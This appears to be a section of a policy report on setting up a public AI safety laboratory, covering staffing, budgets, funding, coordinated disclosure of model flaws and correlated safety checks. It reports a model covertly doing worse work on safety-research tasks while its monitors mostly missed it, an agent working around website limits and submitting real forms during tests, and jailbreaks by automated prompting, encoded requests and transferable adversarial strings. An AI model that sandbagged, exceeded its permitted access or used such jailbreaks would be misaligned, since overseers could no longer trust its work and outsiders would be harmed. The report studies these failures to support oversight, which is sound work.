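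Evaluators should also tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, because the instruction remains clear even if the sandbox fails. In the July incidents, Claude had been told that it had no access when it did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real.

Secure enclaves might add another barrier. *Double Blind Evals* speculates that an enclave could halt a test as soon as a model altered its own weights or test software, because the chip's signed record would no longer match. This would not stop an agent that misused a permitted connection without altering the software.

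Anthropic went further in October and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The change protects outsiders but makes web agents harder to test. A simulated website may lack the odd errors and half-working pages of a real one, so a model could infer that it is being tested.

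A public laboratory could build a large, realistic copy of part of the internet and keep it up to date for all the developers.

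## Recruiting staff and setting the budget

Most of the cost of building that copy of the internet would be wages. Engineers would have to write thousands of believable pages and keep changing them. Much of a public laboratory's other work is just as labour-intensive, so what it achieves will depend heavily on whom it can hire. It needs at least these specialists:

- Evaluation researchers, who design tests and work out how much the results prove.
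- Interpretability researchers, who look for what those tests miss.
- Security specialists, some to attack models and their safeguards and others to protect the laboratory.
- Biologists, chemists and other scientists, who can tell whether a model's dangerous advice would work.
- Software engineers, who build and maintain the testing tools and simulated networks.
- Lawyers, who negotiate access, protect trade secrets and watch for antitrust problems.

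Many tests need several kinds of expert at once. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. A good programmer could write such an algorithm, but a microbiologist is needed to judge whether the chatbot's instructions are useful.

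The Federation of American Scientists' plan for CAISI+ would put 40–60% of the staff into technical research and 25–35% into security work, including attacks on models. Most of the others would work on policy or support. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has costed CAISI's duties, expects test-writing to need the most people at the start. It reasons that finished tests can run for many years without major updates, which would free their writers for other jobs. That looks optimistic, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at UK AISI's Zero Energy network, and two models later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A laboratory should expect to need its test writers permanently.

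### The pay gap

AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the maximum for most US government employees, and pay senior researchers five times that maximum or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The maximum in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, so these multiples come to about $390,000 and $976,000.

The pay gap doesn't affect every post equally. A biologist who leaves a university for the government may well get a rise. The hardest people to afford are those who know how developers train frontier models, and a laboratory needs some of them to compare several companies' training runs.

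UK AISI's experience suggests that pay is only part of the problem. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the American maximum. It still has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Times reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". The leader of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American who could have taken a technology job in San Francisco.

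Recruiting is still difficult for the institute, though, and staff leave when their tours of duty end. A laboratory of 100 people has to hire 50 a year to keep its size if they stay for two years on average, or 25 a year if they stay for four. Short stays also suit some work better than others. Someone can test a new model in a month, but if a study follows several developers through successive training runs, everyone who started it could leave before it ends.

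CAISI has had more trouble with much the same pay. ABC News reports that a new director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. Reuters reports that in about April the Commerce Secretary also invited two presidential advisers to help manage the centre. A researcher considering giving up several hundred thousand dollars a year would want to know who will be running it.

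Recruits would also want to publish. The Federation points out that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts, despite drastically lower salaries, for more freedom in their research. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, and so withholds the chance to publish, one of the few things a government laboratory can offer that a company often can't.

### Four ways to hire

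Congress or the administration can give an institute special hiring authority, which lets it skip parts of the usual federal competition and put some people on higher pay scales. This would speed up hiring, but the scales for senior scientists stopped at $225,700 in 2025, only 16% above the ordinary maximum. An institute that relies on this authority will still lose most candidates who choose mainly on pay.

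A contractor-run laboratory (an FFRDC) can pay more because its employees are not civil servants, but federal law also limits how much of one contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. In 2024 the limit was about $650,000, which would be more than enough for a new PhD but too little for the senior researchers in the Federation's comparison. CAISI would also be supervising people who may earn three times as much as its own staff, and some of its staff would presumably apply for jobs at the laboratory.

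Secondments, in which an employer lends an employee for a fixed period, are the quickest way to get someone who knows how the newest models work. The developer can keep paying the employee, which removes the pay gap. However, the main American law on such loans, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, non-profit organisations and FFRDCs but not ordinary companies. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions another way to bring in outsiders, guest researcher arrangements. The Institute for Progress regards temporary assignments as a stopgap that could not sustain even a small version of CAISI.

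Under a joint appointment, a researcher might spend three days a week at a university and two at the laboratory. They could keep their students and academic freedom, and get access to models that are seldom available at universities. They might also stay for ten years, which few people on a tour of duty would do. The arrangement works badly for classified tests, because many AI researchers at American universities are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a security clearance.

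Joint appointments with universities seem the most neglected of these options. Special hiring authority is worth having because it costs little. An FFRDC is worth the wait if the laboratory needs dozens of people who can train models. Secondments from developers raise problems that changing the pay scale would not fix.

### Taking researchers away from the developers

If the laboratory hires the developers' safety researchers, the developers lose them. Ho and colleagues concede that safety research may go best close to the people building the models, and add that companies need enough safety experts of their own. A researcher who moves may also lose touch with current methods. UK AISI's researchers, for instance, do not receive information about how developers create and train the leading models, so an expert on training who moved there would gradually fall behind.

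Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments and advisory roles for company researchers. They also think the objection would weaken if AI safety became a profession separate from research and development, as financial auditing is separate from running a business.

How much a move costs depends on what the company does next. Suppose that a researcher's work is worth *v* at the company and *w* at the laboratory, and that the company refills the post with someone whose work is worth *rv*. The move does good overall if

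*w* > (1 − *r*)*v*.

If a researcher leaves a company for the laboratory and the replacement is 80% as good, the move breaks even when the researcher's work at the laboratory is worth a fifth of what it was worth at the company. But this assumes that hiring the replacement takes nothing away from safety work elsewhere. If the replacement comes from another safety team, that team also has to replace someone, and so on. The chain ends without a serious loss only when someone is hired from outside the field.

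The laboratory can therefore do less damage by recruiting people who don't yet work on AI safety, such as statisticians, network security specialists and microbiologists. Ho and colleagues expect an international project to attract some of them through its prestige, computing resources and access to models. Training them takes time, however, and the laboratory will still have to hire from developers for the few posts that require recent experience training frontier models, so the objection holds for those posts.

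### Conflicts of interest

People who come from developers often own shares in them. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth $100,000 in early 2023 would have grown to more than $22 million, before allowing for any new shares the company had issued.

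In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances. Researchers who own shares in an AI developer can sell them, and tax law lets them postpone the capital gains tax if the government requires the sale. But shares in a private company may be hard to sell, and people who leave a company usually lose the shares they have not yet earned. For some researchers, this would cost more than the cut in salary.

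Researchers with a large stake in one developer should not test any developer's models, because a bad result for a rival could raise the value of their shares. Barring them only from tests of the company whose shares they hold would not be enough. They could still work on shared tools and do research on open-weight models.

The same reasoning applies to secondments. If Google DeepMind lent the laboratory an engineer, outsiders would doubt a pass the engineer gave to a DeepMind model. If the engineer tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic would worry about what they might take back to DeepMind. The engineer could still help a lot by improving the testing software or teaching permanent staff how developers build automated graders. Dual appointments would need the same limits, so they answer the diversion objection only for work that involves no company's secrets.

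Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to police. A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI next year may hesitate to criticize its latest model harshly, perhaps without noticing. A laboratory could forbid staff, for perhaps a year after leaving, to join any company whose models they had tested. But with pay at a fifth of the industry's, that might put off many of the best applicants. Requiring staff to report job talks immediately and stop testing that company's models would be more practical.

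### What the proposed budgets would buy

CAISI's budget is small. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, puts its latest appropriation at $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. A $10 million government loan, spread over two years, brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a $195,200 salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers.

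UK AISI spends about $80 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's appropriation. It has had £360 million in government backing. In October, the British government promised it an additional £120 million (about $160 million), or 16 years of CAISI's appropriation (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The American proposals cover a wide range:

| Body or proposal | Yearly budget | Staff | Yearly cost per head |
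|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About $80 million | More than 100 technical | Under $800,000 per technical employee |
| CAISI, fully equipped (Institute for Progress) | $84 million | About 185, if everyone costs $350,000 | About $450,000 |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million | 80–150 technical | $840,000 to $1.03 million per technical employee |
| Pilot National AI Laboratory | A few tens of millions | Dozens | Depends on size |
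| Software Engineering Institute, the comparison for a full National AI Laboratory | About $130 million | About 700 | About $186,000 |

CAISI+ would also need $155–275 million to set up, partly because of its high-security site. Its running costs per technical employee are far higher than a salary of $195,200 because they also cover computing, guards, lawyers and all other operating expenses. They are only a little above UK AISI's, which makes the estimate fairly believable.

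The Software Engineering Institute is a less reliable guide. The Federation mentions it to indicate scale, and its $130 million for 700 people works out to about $186,000 each. That has to cover wages, benefits, buildings and equipment, yet it is less than the federal maximum for salary alone. At $350,000 per person, 700 people would cost $245 million, and $130 million would pay for about 370.

Competing for senior researchers would reduce the number of staff further. If the laboratory hired 50 of them at $976,000 each, their pay would take $49 million. The remaining $81 million would employ about 230 others, for a total of 280, and leave nothing for computing. The reimbursement limit would probably prevent such salaries anyway. A government could not employ 700 people, many of them leading AI researchers, on a budget of $130 million.

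Some of these plans budget too little for computing. The Institute for Progress allots it 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million for its fully equipped CAISI. Renting the 512 processors needed to compare several developers' agents would cost about $11 million a year at an assumed price of $2.50 per processor-hour.

Congress has so far considered smaller sums than most of these. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) describes a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. That would roughly pay for the Institute for Progress's "limited" version, which costs $26 million and runs basic tests. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million in an amendment to the bill that would put the centre into law, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The committee's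 senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

The Commerce Department could find some of the money without waiting for Congress. About 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion core research account is flexible, so raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part away from NIST's other laboratories. The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to its AI institute as Britain does. This is a weak argument for a bigger laboratory, because the two countries' institutes test much the same models, and the cost of a test doesn't rise in proportion to a country's budget.

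A pilot of about $30 million seems the best way to start. Sixty people at $350,000 each would cost $21 million and leave $9 million for computing and outside specialists. That is enough to maintain common testing software and attempt one serious study across several developers. The government would also learn whether any developer would take part in the study before spending $275 million on a building.

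### Who should pay

In the notation used earlier, a piece of safety research is worth *nb* to the developers and *e* to everybody else, which is a reason for both to pay. If the government pays for everything, the developers get useful research free, and the laboratory depends on a budget that one administration can cut. If the developers pay voluntarily, the developer with the worst results can stop paying.

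Some developers already contribute in kind. The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are generous, but they cost a company less than their face value and can be spent only on its own products. Accepting them would be awkward for a laboratory whose job was to test those products.

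The American Health Effects Institute shows how a regulator and an industry can fund research together. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 required carmakers to show that their emission controls did not create new health risks. The carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency distrusted each other's science, so in 1980 they set up an institute in Boston and split its core costs roughly equally. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had dismissed. One committee of scientists chooses the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results, and the institute publishes the committee's comments with the results. The institute does not recommend regulations.

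The Health Effects Institute faced its best-known test in the 1990s. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Both sides accepted the institute as a go-between. It chose a new team, which got access to the data, checked them and analysed them in many other ways. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original finding, which went against the interests of the companies that paid half of the institute's core costs.

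An AI laboratory could copy the equal funding, the separate committees and the confidential reanalysis, but its job would be harder. Carmakers all emit much the same pollutants, so a finding about soot does not help Ford sell more cars than Toyota. But a finding that one AI company's agents cheat more than another's could lead a customer to move a large contract. The carmakers also had a legal duty that joint research helped them meet. Most AI developers have no comparable duty, so getting them to fund the laboratory may require a law.

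Such a law could charge each frontier developer a levy in proportion to its revenue, which the tax authority would collect and pass on to the laboratory. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, a levy of 0.042% would raise half of an $84 million budget. No company could withdraw its funding after a bad result. If the government, which would pay the other half, later halved its contribution, the laboratory would lose a quarter of its income but stay open.

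A levy can still give companies influence, as drug regulation shows. Since 1992 drugmakers have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. The fees expire every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over terms such as how fast it will review applications. An AI laboratory funded this way might have to bargain with developers over how many days a test may take. A permanent levy with a formula written into law would leave much less to negotiate.

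### AI agents as safety researchers

These budgets assume that people do most of the work. AI agents already do some safety research well, and if they can replace many of the staff, a small laboratory could do much more research than its headcount suggests.

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure came with a measurement, so an agent could try a method, see the score and try again. A public laboratory could use agents in the same way for problems it can already measure, but much of its work is inventing measurements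 for problems that lack them.

Agents seem much worse at deciding what is worth studying. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models to choose between two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, they did no better, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. General improvements in AI have apparently not yet improved this kind of judgment, although experts disagree with one another often enough that a perfect score would be hard to interpret.

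*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a more troubling problem. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as capabilities research and about 10% when they were framed as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks the model could reasonably have refused many of the tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But a public laboratory has to do that sort of work to find out whether monitors can be fooled.

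A laboratory could check for this by giving an agent matched tasks under both descriptions. Detecting a drop from 16% to 10% would take about 490 independent items under each description, according to the formula used earlier for comparing cheating rates. That is feasible for coding tasks with automatic grading, but nobody has 490 matched copies of an open-ended investigation.

The need to check agents' work limits how many people they can replace. Suppose that agents take over a fraction *a* of the work of 100 people, and that each hour of work they take over needs *c* hours of human checking. The laboratory then needs

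100 × (1 − *a* + *ac*)

people. If agents do 70% of the work and checking takes a tenth of the time, 37 people are enough. If staff have to spend half as long checking the work as they would have spent doing it, the laboratory needs 65. A finding that a model may silently do poor work pushes *c* up, especially in safety research.

The best agents also come from the companies the laboratory would be studying. Using an OpenAI model to read the private reasoning of an unreleased Anthropic model would normally send Anthropic's secrets to OpenAI's computers. An agent might also be too lenient when evaluating models from its own developer. For confidential work, the laboratory could run open-weight agents on its own machines, although these would be some months behind the frontier. For everything else, it could give the same task to agents from two or three developers and have a person investigate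 the disagreements.

Heavy use of agents would also shift spending from wages to computing. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used computing credits worth more than the yearly cost of a government researcher, and OpenAI supplied those credits. A public laboratory would have to buy its own credits to investigate OpenAI without relying on the company's help.

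## Sharing results without spreading the same mistakes

Suppose the laboratory finds a way to word requests that gets one developer's newest model to help make a pathogen. The finding does no good until the developer fixes the model, and other developers' models may have the same weakness. But anyone who learns the wording could leak it. The laboratory therefore has to decide in advance whom to tell about a flaw, when, and in how much detail.

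### From discovery to publication

Software companies call their answer to this problem coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for a repair, and then publishes. For an AI model, the procedure could look like this:

| Stage | Who learns what | What stays confidential | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, within a day | The affected developer gets the working prompts, the transcripts and the model version | The flaw's existence | The laboratory |
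| Repair | The developer's engineers and the laboratory's testers exchange results | Everything, unless someone is already using the flaw | The laboratory sets the deadline and the developer chooses the fix |
| Warning to rivals | Each developer whose model has the weakness gets the prompts that work on its own model | Whose model failed first, and how any developer trained its model | The laboratory, under rules the developers have already seen |
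| Publication | Everyone learns the type of flaw, the models affected, the dates and whether the fix worked | Working prompts, dangerous answers and trade secrets | The laboratory, after the developer has marked its secrets, or the government if the matter is classified |

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally allows 90 days for a repair, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Ninety days seems too long for most flaws in AI products. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one business day, because it runs the product on its own computers and can change it for every customer at once. OpenAI took about three months to strengthen its biological safeguards, but it went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about that time, so a 90-day deadline could expire after most customers had moved to another model.

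The laboratory might give a developer a week to fix a flaw in the software surrounding a model and a month to fix one in a classifier. It could allow longer for retraining a model if the developer blocked the worst uses in the meantime. If a developer missed its deadline, the laboratory could announce that the flaw existed without explaining how to exploit it. None of this helps much with open-weight models, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. The laboratory has to find flaws in these models before release.

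Attacks that work on one model often work on others. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to search for strings of characters that defeat a model's refusals. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. A laboratory with access to all these models could find out which of them shared a flaw and warn only their developers. Telling fewer companies would reduce the risk of a leak. If each company told has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw, telling five creates a risk of about 10%.

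Warning rivals about a flaw early gives them more time to prepare but makes a leak more likely. Chipmakers faced this tradeoff in mid-2017, when Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, which let one program read another's data. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux's public code. By then, Intel had told some large customers but not the US government's computer emergency team.

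Developers that share a flaw should release their repairs on the same day, because one company's repair can reveal the same weakness in the others' systems. A public body is better suited than a company to decide who hears about a flaw first, since a company tends to put its own customers ahead of everyone else.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general scheme. Developers would report risks, incidents and safeguards to governments, outside experts and one another, but would tell only governments the details of how they train their models. Rivals could receive versions without the company's name, though Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may still guess it from the tests described. With five frontier developers, that seems likely, because each recipient has only four candidates to consider, and a report about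 an agent that controls a web browser may narrow them to one or two.

Only developers that contribute information would receive any under their scheme, which discourages free-riding. The rule is sensible for statistics and methods but would be a bad one for dangerous flaws, because the people harmed by an unwarned company's model had no say in whether the company took part.

In 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they had agreed to share safety information voluntarily. Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public. A public laboratory could publish its procedure for sharing safety information and also warn developers outside the group. For antitrust reasons, it would have to leave commercial plans out of what it shares.

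### The precedent of airline data

American airlines compete hard but pool records of what goes wrong on their flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme in 2007. By September 2020 it had data from 41 airlines that accounted for 99% of the country's airline operations. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that won the Commerce Department's cybersecurity contract, holds the data. According to ASIAS, each airline still owns what it submits, no other member can see it directly, and nobody may use it to punish anyone.

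In return, an airline can compare its own figures with an anonymous average and learn about hazards that appear across the industry. A working group examines each possible hazard, and a national safety team decides whether to study it further. Confidentiality is strict. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, even the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes for the government, has had to request summaries case by case under a 2012 agreement.

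AI developers could send a similar body their records of agents breaking rules. Each would learn whether its agents misbehaved more than average without learning which rival did best. However, averages protect members much less well in a small group. If *n* developers have an average rate *m*, a developer whose own rate is *x* can work out that the others average

(*nm* − *x*) / (*n* − 1).

If five developers average 6%, a developer whose own rate is 2% can work out that its rivals average 7%. If there are only two developers, each can work out the other's exact rate. An airline that did the same calculation for a group of 41 would learn little about any one competitor.

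The analogy is also weak because airlines buy the same aircraft from a few manufacturers and fly them through the same airspace. A warning about one type of Boeing is useful to every airline that flies it. AI developers build their own models, and the details that would explain a fault are often the ones they compete on. Airlines also share data under a regulator that can ground them and already requires some reports, so they have more to gain than AI developers do from a system that promises not to punish them.

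Despite these advantages, ASIAS missed a major danger. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Aviation Week's *Your Next Accident May Be Hiding In Your Data* reports that in the 39 months before the accident, commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times.

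Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) says that ASIAS had access to data on such encounters but did not actively monitor them. The airline belonged to ASIAS but could not see those data, and the Army did not take part. Many helicopter operators did not know they had been setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. After a near miss in 2013, local air traffic controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither.

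A laboratory that pooled AI incidents should have staff whose main job is to look for patterns, though Aviation Week points out that patterns are easier to see after a crash. It should also tell each developer promptly about incidents involving its models. The crash investigators recommended a similar rule for aviation, so that operators hear about close calls while the records still exist. Anyone who rejects a proposed fix should have to give reasons in writing. The controllers at Reagan National apparently never received written reasons.

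### Why developers may not use the results

Developers act on flaws that public institutes find in their products. OpenAI, for example, repaired such flaws in 2025. In September of that year, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a way to encode harmful requests so that its classifiers missed them. It responded by redesigning its safeguards instead of only blocking that encoding method.

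Developers also use public tools. Anthropic built its auditing tool, Petri, on UK AISI's Inspect, and at least one developer's platform for testing agents runs on Inspect too. There is much less public evidence of a safeguard spreading from one developer to its rivals, though a company has little reason to announce that it has copied one.

One obstacle to sharing results is that they may not fit another company's systems. For example, a lie detector trained on one model's activations will not work on a model with a different width, because that model's activations are arranged differently. The other company has to train its own detector, and a laboratory could help by supplying the training examples and code along with the finished detector.

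Results can also arrive too late. If the laboratory discovers that a common kind of automated grader teaches models to cheat, a developer can use the finding before a training run but may be unwilling to restart one that has already taken months. UK AISI had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, Anthropic could have added a classifier but could hardly have retrained the model. The laboratory would need to know roughly when each developer plans to train, and to keep those dates secret from the other developers.

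Even a method that fits and arrives on time may make the product slower, more expensive or less helpful. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers that cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also required 23.7% more computing and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would spend another $237 million that a rival without the classifiers would not have to pay. About a year later, Anthropic had a version that needed only about 1% more computing.

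Making a safeguard cheap can do as much for safety as inventing it. Anthropic did this by itself for its own models, but it has little reason to do it for other developers' models. A public laboratory could take methods that work and make them cheaper to use on several developers' models.

### Safety methods that make models more capable

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from people's judgments of its behaviour, partly to help such systems do what people want. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which intensified the race among developers.

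A laboratory could repeat this history by publishing a method that makes agents follow long instructions more faithfully. The agents would break fewer rules, but they would also do more work without supervision, including work for criminals. Kolt and colleagues face this problem when they decide who should receive which information. They would share information about safeguards with rival developers and information about capabilities only with governments, but the newest techniques for aligning models count as both. They leave open who should receive information about those techniques.

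In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, decided to keep most new results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them. Conjecture, a London company, announced in 2022 that it would classify each project as public, private or secret. Secrecy by default would suit a public laboratory badly, since such a laboratory exists to spread its results. Classifying projects before they start seems more useful, because researchers then know what they may publish before they spend a year on the work.

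A case from biology shows how hard it is to decide what to publish after the research is done. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. This was difficult partly because nobody had a good way to send the details only to the scientists who needed them. The board reversed its position three months later, after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in 2012.

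An AI laboratory would have such a channel, so it could use three rules:

- Publish descriptions of failures and the statistics of tests, which seldom help anyone build a stronger model.
- Give methods that make models more reliable to every frontier developer on the same day, and publish them later.
- Hold back methods whose main effect is to make models more capable, or leave that research to others.

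A panel should make these decisions, because researchers want to publish and each developer wants exclusive access to new methods. Ho and colleagues also suggest internal review to protect sensitive information, as long as other scientists can still scrutinise the results. Each decision to withhold should expire after perhaps six months unless the panel renews it, since a method that gives an advantage today may soon be common knowledge.

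Giving reliable methods to all the developers at once avoids favouring one of them but may speed up all of them. People who think haste is the main danger would share less, while those who worry more about unreliable agents already in use would share more, particularly with smaller companies that cannot develop the safeguards themselves.

### How shared checks fail together

A second check on a model is worth less if it tends to miss the same things as the first. Let *E*₁ be 1 if the developer's own check misses a dangerous model and 0 if it catches it, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the laboratory's check. Suppose that each misses a fraction *p* of dangerous models. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is *P*(both miss) − *p*², and each has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Their correlation is therefore

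*ρ* = [*P*(both miss) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

which rearranges to

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 10% and the checks are independent (*ρ* = 0), both miss 1% of dangerous models. If *ρ* is 0.5 instead, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5%, so both miss 5.5%. If the developer drops its own check because the laboratory now has one, 10% get through, as many as before the laboratory existed.

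Relying on one shared test also makes failures happen together. Suppose five developers all make the same dangerous mistake, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. If each developer uses its own independent test, the chance that all five models pass is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five rely on one test, which either detects this kind of mistake or doesn't, the chance is 10%. The expected number of dangerous models that pass is 0.5 in both cases. But when the shared test fails, every developer is selling a dangerous model at once, and customers have no safer one to switch to.

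Nobody has measured *ρ* for two organisations' safety checks. The nearest evidence comes from AI models that answer questions or judge other models' answers. It is also directly relevant because laboratories use models to grade their tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

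Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for repeated runs, nine such judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

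independent ones, and no number of additional judges would raise that above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when independence would predict fewer than one.

Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of open-weight models to judge the same true and false claims. With one way of reading the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading them it rose slightly. When two checks have different miss rates, the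 formula becomes

*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

so a second check that errs differently but more often may add nothing. For example, take a first check that misses 10%. A second check that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 5.5% undetected. One that misses 30%, with a correlation of only 0.2, leaves 5.7%. A laboratory looking for a second opinion should therefore ask how accurate it is as well as how different.

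Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately about two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. A laboratory could test its graders the same way by asking them separately whether an agent followed an instruction and whether it violated that instruction. The method cannot detect an error when both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are as consistent as if they were both right.

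These experiments used questions with known answers, and many of the models are now old, so 0.39 should not be used as an estimate of the correlation between UK AISI's tests and a developer's. Human teams with different access may well make less correlated errors. But if both teams use AI graders, the evidence is a good reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

### When developers learn the test

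A shared test becomes less informative as developers optimise for it. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on public and private tests may be an example, though CAISI could not tell why it arose. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, provides a clearer case. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about two standard deviations above their average.

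A developer can weaken a safety test without meaning to cheat, by retraining a failed model and submitting it again until it passes. Suppose the test misses 10% of dangerous models, and each retraining leaves the danger in place but changes how the model behaves on the test. The chance that the model has passed by the seventh attempt is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The laboratory should count the attempts and publish the number with the result. It should also try a different test on any model that has failed before.

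### Keeping the checks independent

Keeping some tests unpublished makes it harder for developers to train for them, but outsiders cannot examine the questions, and a developer that fails may not learn enough to fix the problem. The laboratory can reduce both problems by publishing tests when it retires them. It would need to write 68 new scenarios a year to replace a third of the 204 needed to compare cheating rates. At three days each, this would take about 200 days, or roughly one full-time writer, so the safeguard is quite cheap.

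Using several methods can catch problems that any one of them would miss. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it, while its activations or training records still show that something is wrong. But using several methods requires deeper access and more kinds of specialist, and the results will sometimes disagree. The laboratory should report these disagreements, because averaging the results would hide a warning from a single method.

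A second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, but the two must share a budget. Suppose one laboratory would miss 10% of dangerous models, and splitting its budget between two would make each miss 15%. Together they would miss 6.1% if the correlation between their misses were 0.3, and 11.2% if it were 0.7. Splitting the budget helps only if the correlation is below about 0.6. It could easily be higher if the laboratories share software, graders and training courses.

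One disadvantage of the common software recommended earlier is that a bug in Inspect could mislead both UK AISI and CAISI. They could keep using Inspect for routine comparisons and rerun the most important tests with separately written software.

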